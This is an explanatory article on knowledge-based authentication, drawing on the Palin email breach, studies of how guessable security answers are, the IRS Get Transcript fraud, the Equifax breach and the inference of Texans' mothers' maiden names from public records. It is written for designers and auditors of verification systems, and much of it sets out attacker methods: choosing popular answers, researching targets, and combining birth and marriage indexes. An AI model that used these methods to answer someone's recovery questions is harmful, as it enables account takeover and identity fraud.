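# Knowledge-based authentication when AI can mine personal data

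## What knowledge-based authentication is

Knowledge-based authentication means accepting that someone is who they claim to be because they can state facts that person should know. Banks, webmail services, phone companies and government agencies have relied on it, and people do much the same informally when a friend calls from an unfamiliar number. The person claiming an identity is called the claimant, and the person or system checking the claim is the verifier.

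A 2008 case shows most of how knowledge-based authentication works. On 16 September 2008, David Kernell, a 20-year-old student in Knoxville, Tennessee, got into the Yahoo mail account of Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and the Republican candidate for US vice president. He did not have her password, but Yahoo let users reset a forgotten password by confirming some personal details. For Palin's account, these were her date of birth, her ZIP code and the place where she met her husband. In an online post quoted in CBS News' *Details Emerge In Palin E-Mail Breach*, the intruder said he found out that the couple had met at high school, tried several wordings, and got through with "Wasilla high". Palin had talked about her high-school romance in Wasilla in her speech to the Republican convention.

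The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tennessee Man Sentenced for Illegally Accessing Former Governor Sarah Palin’s E-Mail Account* gives the official account of what followed. Kernell read the mail and posted screenshots and the new password on a public website so others could get in too. In 2010 a jury convicted him of obstructing justice and of misdemeanor unauthorized access. It acquitted him of wire fraud and could not agree on identity theft. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

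No software failed in the ordinary sense. The reset page received correct answers and did what Yahoo had built it to do.

### Proofing, login and recovery

Organisations put personal questions to three uses, and a design that suits one of them can be wrong for another.

Identity proofing means establishing for the first time that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives the example of a John Smith who applies online for a benefit. The benefit agency first collects enough details (name, address, date of birth, Social Security number) to work out which John Smith he claims to be. It must then find out whether the applicant is that person. GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) describes how several agencies used personal questions for this second step.

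The two steps are easy to confuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's technical rules on digital identity, uses "knowledge-based verification" for questions in identity proofing. Its definition in *Knowledge-Based Verification (KBV)* excludes details that an organisation collects only to find the right record. A date of birth used only to find a file does not prove who typed it. It becomes a test only when the verifier treats a correct one as evidence, as Yahoo did with Palin's on its reset page.

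Login comes later, when the claimant must show that an existing account is theirs. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as proving control of something already bound to the account, such as a password or a device. Some banks have added a personal question at login as an extra check.

Account recovery is giving an existing user access again after they have lost their password or device. Palin's account was broken into through this process, where the commercial pressure to use personal questions was strongest. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, written shortly after the break-in, describes the problem for a free mass-market service: users lose passwords all the time, refuse to take precautions beforehand, and will not accept losing the account, while spammers attack the recovery process every day. In 2009 the four most popular webmail providers (AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) all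 used personal questions to reset passwords, so a strong password did little to protect an account if an attacker could answer a question such as the name of the user's pet.

A verifier recovering an account has dealt with the real user before and could have given them a random code at sign-up. During identity proofing, the verifier has no history with the applicant, so it has to get facts about them from someone who does, usually a company that keeps records on consumers.

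### Security questions, credit-file questions and shared memories

A security question is one whose answer the user registered in advance. Suppose a woman opens a webmail account, picks "What was your first pet's name?" from a menu and types "Biscuit". If she later forgets her password, the reset page shows her the question, and she can choose a new password after typing "Biscuit" again. In *What's in a Name?*, Bonneau, Just and Matthews describe this as a protocol in which the claimant sends an identity, the verifier sends back a question, the claimant sends an answer, and the verifier counts the wrong answers for each account. The verifier uses this count for throttling, which means blocking further tries after too many wrong answers.

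Such questions cover a narrow range of topics. In *Personal Knowledge Questions for Fallback Authentication*, Rabkin (2008) examined how banking websites let customers back in after a lost password, and gathered 216 questions from 11 financial institutions. About a third asked for a person's name and a fifth for a place. Users who write their own questions choose similar topics. In a collection of roughly 500 user-written questions that Bonneau and colleagues cite, 34% asked for a person's name, 20% for a place, 15% for a pet's name and 22% for a favourite, such as a film, singer or car.

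The verifier, or a company working for it, generates credit-file questions from commercial records about the person, so the user doesn't register any answers beforehand. An applicant for an online government account might give his name and Social Security number, then be asked which company on a short list holds his car loan and which of four streets he once lived on. If his answers match the file, the agency treats him as the person in the file. The US Social Security Administration used such questions to admit people to its "My Social Security" service. The industry also calls these questions "dynamic", because software composes them on the spot, or "out-of-wallet", because a stolen wallet would not contain the answers.

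A shared-memory challenge is a question one person asks another about something they experienced together. For example, a father gets a call from an unknown number, and the caller says she is his daughter and has lost her phone. He asks what went wrong on the last night of their camping trip, and she says the dog ate the sausages. He asks whose dog, and when she says it was the neighbours', he is fairly sure she is his daughter.

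Toomim, Zhang and colleagues, in *Social Access Control for Social Media Using Shared Knowledge Questions*, turned this habit into software. In their Facebook prototype, someone sharing photos could attach a question such as "what is our school mascot" instead of listing permitted viewers, and anyone who knew the answer could see the photos. This works well for a photo album because one short question lets in a whole circle of friends. But someone who needs to recognise a single person has to ask about a memory that only the two of them share.

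Unlike the reset page, the father can forgive a wrong word, hear hesitation, and ask an unplanned follow-up question. No organisation keeps the answer to his question on file, although a message or photo caption from the trip may well contain it.

### What has to be true for a question to work

All three forms assume that the real person remembers the answer, that the verifier can check it, and that nobody else can find it.

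People often forget their own answers. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) had participants answer the questions that the four webmail providers used, and found that they forgot 20% of their answers within six months. The results looked worse in real use. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) examined millions of recovery attempts at Google and found that about 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not give their answer when they needed it.

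Checking answers is difficult because a legitimate user's answer may not exactly match the stored one. *Love and authentication* (2008), a paper on authenticating people who have forgotten their passwords, attributes wrongful rejections to answers that are unclear or change over time, and to ambiguous or error-prone typing. A favourite film may change, and a birthplace can be given as a hospital, a suburb or a city. Slides on the Google study by Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues list five ways of typing a single American phone number.

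As for secrecy, GAO describes federal agencies as assuming that only the true owner of an identity would know what was in the credit file. Palin's case was an extreme failure of that assumption, because she had described her courtship at a convention, which few people do. Most people's answers are less public than hers but still far from secret.

These requirements also conflict with each other. In the Google data, users were worst at remembering the answers to the questions with potentially the best security, such as their first phone number, and the researchers concluded that finding a question both secure and memorable was next to impossible. There is a more basic conflict between checking an answer and keeping it secret, because a verifier can only check an answer against a copy that somebody has stored. For credit-file questions, that copy belongs to a company that collects such facts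 as a business, and such companies leak data, as Equifax did in 2017 with the records of at least 145.5 million people.

### Why an answer is not a password

The security technologist Bruce Schneier treats the secret question as an inferior backup password. In *Sarah Palin's E-Mail*, Schneier (2008) argued that the answer is much easier to guess than a good password and that the information is far more public, a complaint he had first made in 2005. He was willing to bet that the name of his family's first pet was in a database somewhere.

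A password is a string that somebody made up to get into one system, whereas the answer to a personal question is a fact that was true before the account existed. Its appeal is that the user remembers it without having to learn it, but other people also know it or have it on file, and every verifier who asks the same question gets the same answer. A claimant who answers truthfully usually discloses the full answer, so a fake website or a dishonest call-centre clerk can use it elsewhere. After a leak, a user can replace a password but cannot change a fact such as their birthplace.

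The mother's maiden name has the longest record of use for this purpose. In a 1906 speech to a section of the American Bankers Association, the Baltimore banker William M. Hayden described the cards on which his bank took a new customer's signature, along with birthplace, residence, occupation, age and mother's maiden name. He valued the last as a "strong test of identity", since people outside the family rarely knew it. He also remarked that outsiders rarely tried to withdraw a customer's money. If so, the test worked best against people who seldom tried to get past it, since relatives knew the name. The idea was still in use in 1925, when a bank in London, Ontario, was presenting it as a novelty, and Reuters' *Bank Plans to Stop Cashing of Cheques by Unauthorised People* reported the opinion that it was nearly "burglar-proof".

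The records later became easier to access. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite a finding that birth and marriage records are enough to deduce the mother's maiden name of at least 30% of Texas residents. Hayden's tellers could treat that name as family knowledge, but strangers could now work out such names in bulk, even if nobody had been careless with them.

Some users recognize this problem and give false answers. Like a password, a made-up answer isn't in any public record and can be replaced, but the user has to remember it, which defeats the purpose of asking for a fact. Of the users who told Bonneau and colleagues that they had given false answers, 37% said they did so to make the answers harder to guess. Taken together, however, their false answers were easier to guess, because people disguise things in predictable ways.

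### Two kinds of error, four kinds of attacker

A verifier can make two kinds of error. False acceptance lets an impostor in, and false rejection turns the real person away. Most design choices reduce one error but increase the other. The intruder in Palin's case already had the right fact when he tried "high" and "high school", but Yahoo's page rejected both answers because the wording did not match. A page that accepted looser wording would frustrate honest users less, but it would probably have admitted him sooner. Stricter throttling might have stopped him before he found the wording that worked, but it would also have locked out some real users who mistyped their answers.

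The rate of false acceptance depends on who the attacker is, so a single figure for the strength of a question means little without a specified attacker. It is useful to distinguish four kinds of attacker.

A stranger who knows nothing about the account holder can guess common answers. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, guessing the most popular answers of other participants matched 13% of answers within five tries, though the researchers attributed this partly to participants living in the same area. Such an attacker does not need to open a particular account and can try another when the common answers fail. Throttling guesses on each account slows the attacker but does not prevent the attack. Requiring more than a correct answer to recover an account, as Google did, helps more.

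An acquaintance, such as a relative, colleague or former spouse, targets one person and already knows something about them. Schechter and colleagues asked acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with a webmail password to guess the answers, and they got 17% right. Acquaintances whom the participants did trust got 28% right, according to a press report on the study of 130 people, which Naughton reproduces in *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*. Shared-memory challenges are particularly vulnerable to acquaintances because some of them were present at the event in question.

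A credit-file question can fail completely against an attacker who holds breached data, because the attacker may have a copy of the same file the software used to write the question. GAO reports that this danger led NIST to issue guidance in 2017 that effectively barred federal agencies from using such questions for sensitive applications.

An attacker with the full record holds everything recorded about a person, including breached data, public records, posts, mail and messages. Obscure facts, and facts that no company keeps on file, no longer stop this attacker if anyone ever wrote them down or wrote down enough for someone to infer them. Kernell needed only the small part of such a record that a search engine returned.

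These attackers can use one another's methods. Someone who knows only a customer's home town can already guess surnames better than someone who does not. Bonneau, Just and Matthews nevertheless sharply distinguished attacks on a chosen person from attacks on whichever accounts the attacker can get into, and judged that the former are powerful but do not scale. That judgement was sound when the research took a person hours. If a language model can collect the data and draw the inferences for very little money, research like Kernell's on a vice-presidential candidate becomes worth doing on anyone with a bank account.

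## How to measure whether an answer can be guessed

The strength of a personal question is measured by the probability that a given attacker gives an accepted answer before the verifier blocks further tries. Calculating it takes little more than addition and multiplication, but choosing the right probabilities to use is harder because they depend on what the attacker already knows about the person.

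### The guessing success rate

Suppose a webmail provider asks for the name of a user's first pet and allows three tries. 1% of users registered "Max", 0.8% "Bella" and 0.7% "Lucky", and every other name is rarer. An attacker who knows nothing about the account holder does best by trying those three names, which gets them into about 2.5% of accounts.

That 2.5% is the guessing success rate, the probability that an attacker finds the answer within a fixed number of tries. To calculate it for any question, list the possible answers from most to least common and call their shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The rate for k tries, written λ(k), is the sum of the first k shares:

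λ(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

In their study of names, Bonneau and colleagues set k to the number of wrong answers the verifier allows. The rate therefore depends on both the question and the throttling policy, and raising the limit from three tries to ten weakens every question.

An attacker with a long list of accounts may make only one try on each. Then only p₁ matters, and security engineers usually express it in bits, as the min-entropy:

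min-entropy = −log₂ p₁

With a min-entropy of one bit, the best single guess succeeds half the time, and each further bit halves that chance. For the pet question, p₁ is 1%, which gives 6.6 bits. The success rate over k tries, λ(k), converts to bits as log₂(k / λ(k)). A rate of 2.5% over three tries gives log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, so the attacker has the same chance as someone with three guesses at a number chosen at random from 1 to 120. Rabkin counted a bank's question as guessable if a single guess would be right for more than 1% of the public, a common threshold in assessing authentication.

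### Why average entropy misleads

Many designers reach for a different measure, Shannon entropy, which averages over all possible answers:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer, if each question can split the remaining possibilities in any way (for example, "Does the name come before M in the alphabet?"). An attacker cannot search this way because a reset page accepts only complete guesses. The average also includes thousands of rare names that no sensible attacker would try. These names raise the entropy without making a common answer such as "Max" any harder to guess.

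Bonneau and colleagues calculated both measures from census tables, pet registers and similar public data. The last column below shows the share of accounts that three guesses would open, calculated from their figures.

| Answer | Shannon entropy (bits) | Strength at three tries (bits) | Accounts opened in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean surname | 4.6 | 2.7 | 46% |
| UK city | 8.5 | 4.4 | 14% |
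| Pet name, Los Angeles | 11.7 | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| US surname | 14.9 | 7.2 | 2.0% |
| UK primary school | 13.8 | 12.1 | 0.07% |

Three guesses at a pet's name open about 33 accounts in 1,000, whereas its Shannon entropy of 11.7 bits would imply fewer than one. Shannon entropy can also misrank answers by how hard they are to guess. A US surname has higher entropy than a UK primary school, yet three guesses succeed about thirty times as often against the surname, because so many people are called Smith and no primary school has that large a share of the country's pupils.

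Shannon entropy can overstate how hard an answer is to guess by any amount. If half of all users give the same answer, spreading the other half over more and more different answers raises the entropy without limit, but an attacker still gets into half the accounts on the first guess. The average number of guesses needed has the same flaw, because it assumes that the attacker keeps guessing until the answer turns up, while an attacker with many accounts to choose from gives up on the hard ones.

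The guessing success rate is also easier to estimate, because it depends only on the most common answers, which appear even in a modest sample. Bonneau and colleagues tested this in the 2015 study of Google's recovery questions by paying 1,000 people recruited online to answer two of the questions. The survey took less than a day and cost $100, and its results worked very well for guessing real users' answers. A verifier can measure its own questions this way before using them, and an attacker can also use the method.

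All of this assumes that the verifier limits the number of guesses. If someone steals the file of answers, that limit no longer applies, even if the verifier stored the answers in scrambled (hashed) form. A few thousand guesses per account would then recover the majority of answers for most of the types that Bonneau and colleagues examined.

### What the attacker knows about this person

So far the attacker has known only how common each answer is in the population. An attacker who knows something about the account holder should use different probabilities. If E stands for that evidence, the calculation becomes:

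λ(k | E) = the sum of the k largest values of P(answer | E)

P(answer | E) is the probability of an answer given the evidence E. The question's strength for this person depends on how probable the most likely answers are given E, no matter how much other people's answers vary.

For example, a user might register "Biscuit", a name too rare for a stranger to try, as the name of her first pet. Years later she posts a photograph of the three dogs her family owned when she was small, and the caption names them without saying which came first. If there is a 10% chance that she registered something else, such as a hamster's name or a false answer, and the three dogs' names are equally likely, each has a probability of 30%. An attacker who has seen the post then succeeds 90% of the time in three tries, up from 2.5%, and the min-entropy falls from 6.6 bits to 1.7. The verifier wouldn't notice the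 change, because the pet names of its users as a whole are as varied as before.

Suppose one customer in ten has such a post and the attacker can find it. The attacker's success rate over all customers is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 2.5%, or about 11%, and four-fifths of the break-ins come from these exposed customers. An attacker who can tell in advance which customers are exposed will try only those, and will succeed nine times in ten. For a verifier, the share of customers whose answer an attacker can find therefore matters far more than the popularity of "Max".

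Weaker evidence also helps an attacker. By Bonneau and colleagues' figures, three guesses at an American's first name succeed about 4% of the time. If the attacker knows that the person is a man born in the 1950s, as a user's father might be, three guesses succeed about 12% of the time. A typically Spanish surname also narrows down the first name. The researchers wrote that knowing someone's ethnicity might roughly double an attacker's efficiency, but their table shows a larger effect for first names among Facebook users, where the success rate for three guesses rises from about 1.5% to 5.4%. Primary schools are the strongest entry in the table above, but an attacker who knows which village someone grew up in may have only one school to try.

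A verifier can make answers harder for a stranger to guess by refusing some of the popular ones. Bonneau and colleagues worked out the best way to do this, which is to reject common answers at random, just often enough that the most popular answers become equally common, and ask the user a different question of the same kind. Rejecting 10% of surnames overall would add 3.6 bits of security against a stranger with three tries, making their guesses about twelve times less likely to succeed. People with common surnames would face far more rejections than others, with "Smith" refused 94% of the time. Rejecting popular answers also doesn't stop an attacker who has read the maiden name in a wedding announcement.

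### Combining several questions

Verifiers often respond to weak questions by registering more of them. Whether this helps depends partly on how the verifier uses them. If the verifier picks one question at random, an attacker's chance of success is the average of the chances for each question. If the claimant may choose which question to answer, the attacker can pick the one that is easiest to guess. If the claimant must answer all of them, the attacker's chance is the product of the individual chances, but only if the answers are independent, meaning that someone who knows one is no more likely to know another.

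Many banks once used the first rule. Most of the banks in Rabkin's survey that let customers pick their questions asked only one at recovery, including a bank with more than 100 questions on its menu. At least a third of the questions were guessable at most of the institutions, so Rabkin estimated that a blind first guess would succeed at least 0.3% of the time. Even this low rate matters because software can make such guesses against thousands of accounts with almost no effort.

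Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, used Google's data to estimate the effect of requiring correct answers to every question, although Google itself never asked more than one. Given ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of finding a user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of finding the father's middle name. The chance of finding both was 1%, the product of the two. Recall rates multiply in the same way. Users remembered the city 79% of the time and the middle name 74% of the time, so they would have remembered both only 59% of the time. Compared with asking for the city alone, adding the second question would have cut the attacker's chance by a factor of seven and shut out another fifth of the real users.

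An attacker's chance of guessing both answers depends on whether the page reveals which one was wrong. If it does, the attacker can work on the questions separately and use all three tries on each. If the page only rejects the pair, three tries cover just three pairs of answers, and the chance is lower than the product of the chances of guessing each answer in three tries.

Multiplying the success rates for individual questions badly understates the risk when one source answers them all. Suppose a bank asks for a first pet, a birthplace and a mother's maiden name, and a stranger would find each of them 2.5% of the time. Multiplying gives one success in 64,000. But suppose that for 5% of customers the attacker holds an archive of family mail containing all three answers. The attack always works against those customers, so the overall success rate is at least 5%, or 3,200 times the calculated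 figure. A fourth question about the family would barely lower that rate, since the archive probably contains that answer too. It would still turn away more real customers, because people forget answers whether or not those answers have leaked.

Even without a leak, answers about one family are rarely fully independent. Bonneau and colleagues found that the name Maria Gonzalez was far more common among Facebook users than the separate frequencies of "Maria" and "Gonzalez" would predict. Correctly guessing one family name can therefore help an attacker guess the next.

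A sounder calculation therefore starts from the sources an attacker might hold. For each source, the designer estimates the share of customers it covers and the chance that someone holding it would pass the whole set of questions. The overall rate is the sum of these chances, weighted by the shares. Customers whom no source covers count at the stranger's rate, and a customer whom two sources cover should count once, under the two combined. For an attacker with the full record, all the sources merge into one, so the number of questions hardly matters. The result then depends on whether at least one of the answers was never recorded and cannot be inferred.

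### Guesses by partners and acquaintances

Researchers first tested personal questions as an improvement on passwords. In *A Comparison of Password Techniques for Multilevel Authentication Mechanisms* (Zviran and Haga, 1990), 103 graduate students answered 20 questions about themselves and invented a password. When they answered the same questions three months later, on average 74% of their answers matched, but only 27% of the students could reproduce the password. Factual answers matched more often than opinions, at 84% against 70%. The mother's maiden name matched 93% of the time and the favourite restaurant 50%.

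These averages make the system that Zviran and Haga had in mind look more reliable for legitimate users than it would be. It would draw five of a user's 20 questions at random and admit the user only if all five answers matched. A student who could reproduce 15 of the 20 answers, slightly better than average, would pass only 19% of the time, or 63% if the system allowed one miss. Zviran and Haga recognized that a real system would have to tolerate some misses, but that allowing too many would let intruders in.

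How much it would help an intruder depends on how well other people know the answers. A second paper by Zviran and Haga, *Cognitive Passwords* (1990), reported that even people socially close to the user found the answers difficult to guess. Their 1991 follow-up makes that hard to accept. As Rabkin describes it, romantic partners got 38% of the answers right with a single guess at each, about half the users' own rate. *Cost-Effective Computer Security* (1996) describes a similar result with 86 New Zealand undergraduates, who recalled 80% of their answers after two weeks, while a parent, partner or other close person guessed 39.5%.

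If the answers are treated as independent, a partner who knows 38% of them would answer all five drawn questions correctly 0.8% of the time. Allowing one wrong answer raises the partner's chance of passing to about 7%. The true figures are probably higher, because a partner who knows one answer tends to know others.

Acquaintances guess fewer answers than partners do, but still far more than strangers should be able to. In the 2009 webmail study by Schechter and colleagues, even acquaintances the participants didn't trust guessed 17% of answers. Guessing popular answers worked for 13%. That figure is a less reliable estimate for strangers because the participants lived in one area, but it shows how much a local attacker gains from knowing only where the victims live.

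### Guesses against millions of accounts

Laboratory studies of this kind involved around 100 people, with no real accounts at stake. For Google's 2015 study, Bonneau and colleagues had hundreds of millions of registered answers, with more than 100,000 in each group they analysed. They also used about 11 million recovery claims from 2013 to measure how often users could give their answers.

A single guess of "pizza" matched an English speaker's favourite food 19.7% of the time. Success rates also varied widely between countries and languages. Bursztein and Caron report that with ten guesses, an attacker would find a Korean speaker's city of birth 39% of the time, a Spanish speaker's father's middle name 21% of the time, and an Arabic speaker's first teacher nearly 24% of the time. A verifier that tests a question only on American users therefore doesn't know how easily the answers of users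 in Seoul can be guessed.

The study also found that answers were easier to guess than public name statistics had suggested, partly because some people gave false ones. Bonneau and colleagues report that a single guess matched 4.2% of English speakers' answers when the question asked for a frequent flyer number, which should be impossible to guess. That success rate corresponds to a min-entropy of 4.6 bits, less than for a pet's name. Many people evidently had no such number, or did not want to give it, and typed the same few substitutes. Counting the possible numbers would therefore have greatly overstated the question's strength.

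Later in 2015, *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (Golla and Dürmuth, 2015) found that untruthful answers may weaken questions outside Google too. It examined 3.9 million answers leaked from a dating website, which had stored them as readable text. After such a leak, an attacker no longer needs to estimate which answers are common, because the real list is in circulation.

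### Memorable answers are easier to find

Only 9% of users could answer the frequent flyer question when recovering an account, and a stranger's single guess succeeded almost half as often as the real user did. Recall was 22% for library card numbers and 55% for first phone numbers. About three-quarters of users could give their father's middle name, but that is also much easier to guess.

Some answers stop working because the fact changes. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* gives Google's figures for favourite food: 74% of users answered correctly after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year.

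Rabkin had found the same conflict by a different method in 2008. He labelled each of the 215 questions in his tables by whether people would remember the answer, whether a stranger could guess it, and whether someone who knew the victim's name could find it online. The labels were his own judgements, and one bank supplied half the questions, but the pattern is strong. Slightly over 70% of the memorable questions could be researched online, against 25% of those he thought people would forget. Only about a third of all the questions were neither guessable nor researchable. His explanation was that people are more likely to have written down the things they easily remember. For example, the name of a first school comes up in conversation, on a CV and in a reunion notice, whereas the name of a kindergarten teacher rarely comes up, which is also why the user has forgotten it.

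The webmail study, quoted in Dark Reading's *Study*, concluded that people are less likely to choose questions that are hard to guess, and less likely to remember the answers if they do. In Rabkin's survey of 46 online banking users, 70% said memorability was very important in choosing a question, and 44% said the same of security. Most respondents were technically educated, and a fifth had taken a computer security course.

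Bonneau and colleagues found that account recovery at Google succeeded 81% of the time with a code sent to a phone and 75% with email, compared with 61% for English-language security questions in the United States and 44% for French ones in France. This was not a controlled comparison, since people who can receive a code already have a working phone or a second mailbox, and the users left with only a question may have been harder to help. But for anyone with a phone or mailbox on file, the personal question was easier for an attacker to get past and less likely to work for the owner. This undermines the earlier defense of security questions, that a weak method was better than locking people out.

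### Why these rates are a floor

All of these rates come from attackers with limited means. The Google figures describe guesses from a list of popular answers by someone who knows nothing about the account holder. An attacker who has researched the victims can still try the popular answers, so if the attacker uses the evidence sensibly, the success rate averaged over many victims cannot fall below the stranger's. It can fall for an individual, for instance if a post mentions the wrong dog. With the same question, users and limit on tries, a verifier should therefore expect an attacker who uses AI to research victims to succeed, on average, at least as often as the 2015 figures show.

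The guessing rates for partners and acquaintances do not necessarily apply to a stranger with a language model, because some of what a former spouse knows was never written down. For partners and acquaintances themselves, the rates are a lower bound, because they can now add research to what they remember. In 2008, when that research meant typing names into a search engine, Rabkin already expected the partners' 38% to rise for this reason.

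Rabkin's survey gives the best idea of how far the lower bound might fall below the real figure. He judged that 144 of the 215 questions could be researched, but that software could answer only 35 of them by itself, mostly by reading the labelled fields of a social network profile. The other 109 needed a person to read old web pages and newspaper items, or to take two steps, such as finding out which high school somebody attended and then looking up its mascot. In his account, personal questions were secure because the information was hard to retrieve. He expected that protection to shrink as search improved, and he considered questions about a picture the user had uploaded a stronger alternative, because software could not yet search by image. Language models can read free text, follow a two-step lookup and identify what a photograph shows, so most of those 109 questions no longer need a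 person to research them.

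## Where the answers leak

A designer can estimate how many customers' answers an attacker could already have by finding where each answer is written down. Nearly every fact used in a personal question is in a record made for another purpose. A lender records a car loan, a county clerk records a marriage, and an aunt captions a photograph. An audit lists these records, estimates what share of customers each one covers, and describes how an outsider might get a copy. It should also establish whether each fact can change after a leak.

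### Credit bureaus and data brokers

Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports to lenders. Data brokers compile similar files from public records and other companies. Together, they hold the answers to credit-file questions about past addresses, phone numbers, lenders and loan amounts. Broker files often list relatives, which can reveal a mother's maiden name.

A fraud against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows what a thief can do with such data. In January 2014 the IRS opened a web service called Get Transcript, where taxpayers could download their past tax information. A claimant had to enter a code sent to an email address, supply five personal details and answer credit-file questions. The claimant chose the email address, so the code did not help prove identity. In May 2015 IRS security staff noticed a backlog of bounced confirmation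 emails and traced them to suspicious mail domains. The IRS took the service offline a week later.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, broke down the first group of attempts in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially Affected* (2016). Thieves made 224,688 attempts and got the five personal details right in 151,943 of them. They also passed the credit-file questions in 124,870 (82%) of those 151,943 attempts.

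The thieves presumably picked people whose data they already had, so their 82% success rate does not apply to taxpayers in general. The IRS (2015) said they had obtained Social Security information, dates of birth and street addresses elsewhere before they started. They could find many of the remaining answers with ordinary online search tools, according to FCW's *IG: 700,000 taxpayer accounts could be compromised* (2016).

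The IRS (2016) first identified about 114,000 taxpayers whose transcripts thieves had accessed. As investigators searched further back, it added 220,000 possible cases in August 2015 and 390,000 in February 2016, for a total of about 724,000. The last group is less certain because TIGTA found most of it by looking for email addresses used on ten or more accounts, and the IRS noted that some of these could belong to relatives or tax preparers. But 28 of the addresses were each used to target more than 1,000 accounts, and throttling failed attempts does little to stop an attacker who can answer correctly.

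The thieves could use the transcripts to file convincing false tax returns. The IRS blocked $119 million in refunds as likely identity theft on returns filed after the first group of break-ins. It paid $62 million on other such returns it had not treated as fraudulent, though real taxpayers may have filed some of them. Some transcripts also listed the Social Security numbers of children or former spouses, which the thieves could use to impersonate more people.

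### The Equifax breach

Two years later Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, lost personal data on nearly half the country's population. GAO reconstructed the events from the company's account. On 8 March 2017 a government team warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used package for building web applications. Equifax circulated the warning internally, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix never received it. Two days after the warning, intruders found the flaw in the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports.

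The theft began on 13 May. Attackers used the portal to search other Equifax systems, found unencrypted usernames and passwords, and gained access to 48 databases beyond the original three. They ran about 9,000 queries. Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic, but an expired certificate let encrypted traffic through unchecked. Staff discovered the intrusion on 29 July, after replacing the certificate. The attack had lasted about 76 days, and Equifax did not tell the public until 7 September.

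The Equifax attackers took names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and driver's license numbers, though not every item for every person. They also took about 209,000 credit card numbers, and dispute documents, such as utility bills, containing data on about 182,000 people. Equifax first estimated that the breach affected 143 million US consumers, and raised this to 145.5 million in October 2017. In March 2018 it identified 2.4 million people whose names and partial license details had been taken, some of whom were already in the earlier total. EPIC's *Equifax Data Breach* gives a figure of 148 million, which appears to add the two groups without accounting for the overlap.

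GAO's account does not suggest that the attackers copied credit histories. Equifax used its core credit-reporting databases to identify the people in the stolen data, and it said the databases it used for such matching were unaffected. So for most victims, the stolen files probably did not include lenders' names. The files still weakened credit-file questions in several ways.

The details stolen from Equifax were the kind a claimant has to supply before the questions appear. The IRS said it asked for Social Security information, date of birth, tax filing status and street address at that stage of Get Transcript, and the Equifax files contained all of these except filing status. About a third of the attempts in the Get Transcript fraud failed at that stage.

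The stolen addresses also answered a common type of question, about past addresses, because an address that was current in 2017 is now a past address for anyone who has since moved. Knowing only some of the answers helps a great deal when the questions are multiple choice. Someone guessing blindly at four questions with five options each has a 1 in 625 chance of passing, but an attacker who knows two of the answers has a 1 in 25 chance.

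The breach mattered more because Equifax also sold identity verification. Its largest federal customers for this service were the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service. GAO reported in 2019 that, after the breach, some federal agencies began to move away from knowledge-based questions.

Ordinary fraudsters may never have obtained the Equifax files, since US prosecutors charged members of the Chinese military with the theft. But there were other sources of such data. The Atlanta Fed's *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Still Effective?* (2013) had already cited a report that an identity-theft service had hacked some of the country's largest data aggregators and tried to sell what it found.

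The 2024 breach of National Public Data, a background-check company, put a similar file into wide circulation. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that a criminal offered 2.9 billion rows of the company's data for $3.5 million that April, with samples showing names, addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. Many news outlets mistook the row count for the number of people. A lawsuit described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, alleged that the data also covered at least three decades of addresses and information about parents and siblings. If so, an attacker could use one file to answer both a credit-file question about old streets and a security question about family. However, Have I Been Pwned's *National Public Data Breach*, an entry on a site that tracks leaked data, marks the breach as unverified and says the data's origin and accuracy remain in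 question. Errors protect some individuals, but an attacker with a long list can move on to the next person.

### Public registers

Birth, marriage, death, voter and property records contain answers to questions about family names, birthplaces and past addresses. Even when no single record contains the whole answer, an attacker may be able to work it out by combining two that look harmless. Griffith and Jakobsson (2005) demonstrated this with mothers' maiden names in *Messin' with Texas*, using simple matching rules and no AI.

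Texas withheld parents' names from its public birth index for only 50 years, so the index directly listed the mother's maiden name for people born between 1923 and 1949. Griffith and Jakobsson obtained these names for 1,114,680 men. Women were harder to identify because many had changed their surnames, but matching brides by name and year of birth added 288,751 women.

For younger people, they combined birth records with the state's marriage index for 1966 to 2002. A birth record gave the child's surname, year and county of birth, and a marriage record gave the groom's surname and the bride's maiden name. They assumed that the parents had the child's surname and had married in the county of birth during the five years ending in the year of birth. For a child named Evangelista born in 1980, they would look for men named Evangelista who married in that county between the late 1970s and 1980.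 If there was only one such marriage, the bride's maiden name was probably the mother's.

Even when several marriages match a child, an attacker may be able to guess the mother's maiden name, because many of the brides may share it. In one of the paper's examples, 40 marriages match the child and 30 of the brides are named Martinez, so a single guess of "Martinez" has a 75% chance of success.

From the child's surname alone, this method narrowed the mother's maiden name to one possibility for about 1% of the birth records. Adding the county and the five-year window raised the proportion to 29.8%, or 2,355,828 people. Among children with a suffix such as "Jr.", whose fathers share their first name, it was 60.5%. Across all their methods, Griffith and Jakobsson could deduce the mothers' maiden names of about 4.1 million Texans.

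A single remaining name may still be wrong. If the parents married in another state, or never married, the search can return a different couple with the same surname. Griffith and Jakobsson acknowledged that a narrower window produces more single-name results but is more likely to miss the real marriage. However, they used only four of the seven clues they had listed, leaving out, among others, a child's middle name, which is often the mother's maiden name.

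Texas took its birth indexes off the web in October 2000 out of concern that adopted children would use them to identify their biological parents, but Griffith and Jakobsson later found copies on the Internet Archive and a genealogy site. An audit therefore has to count records that were once public, even if the official page is gone.

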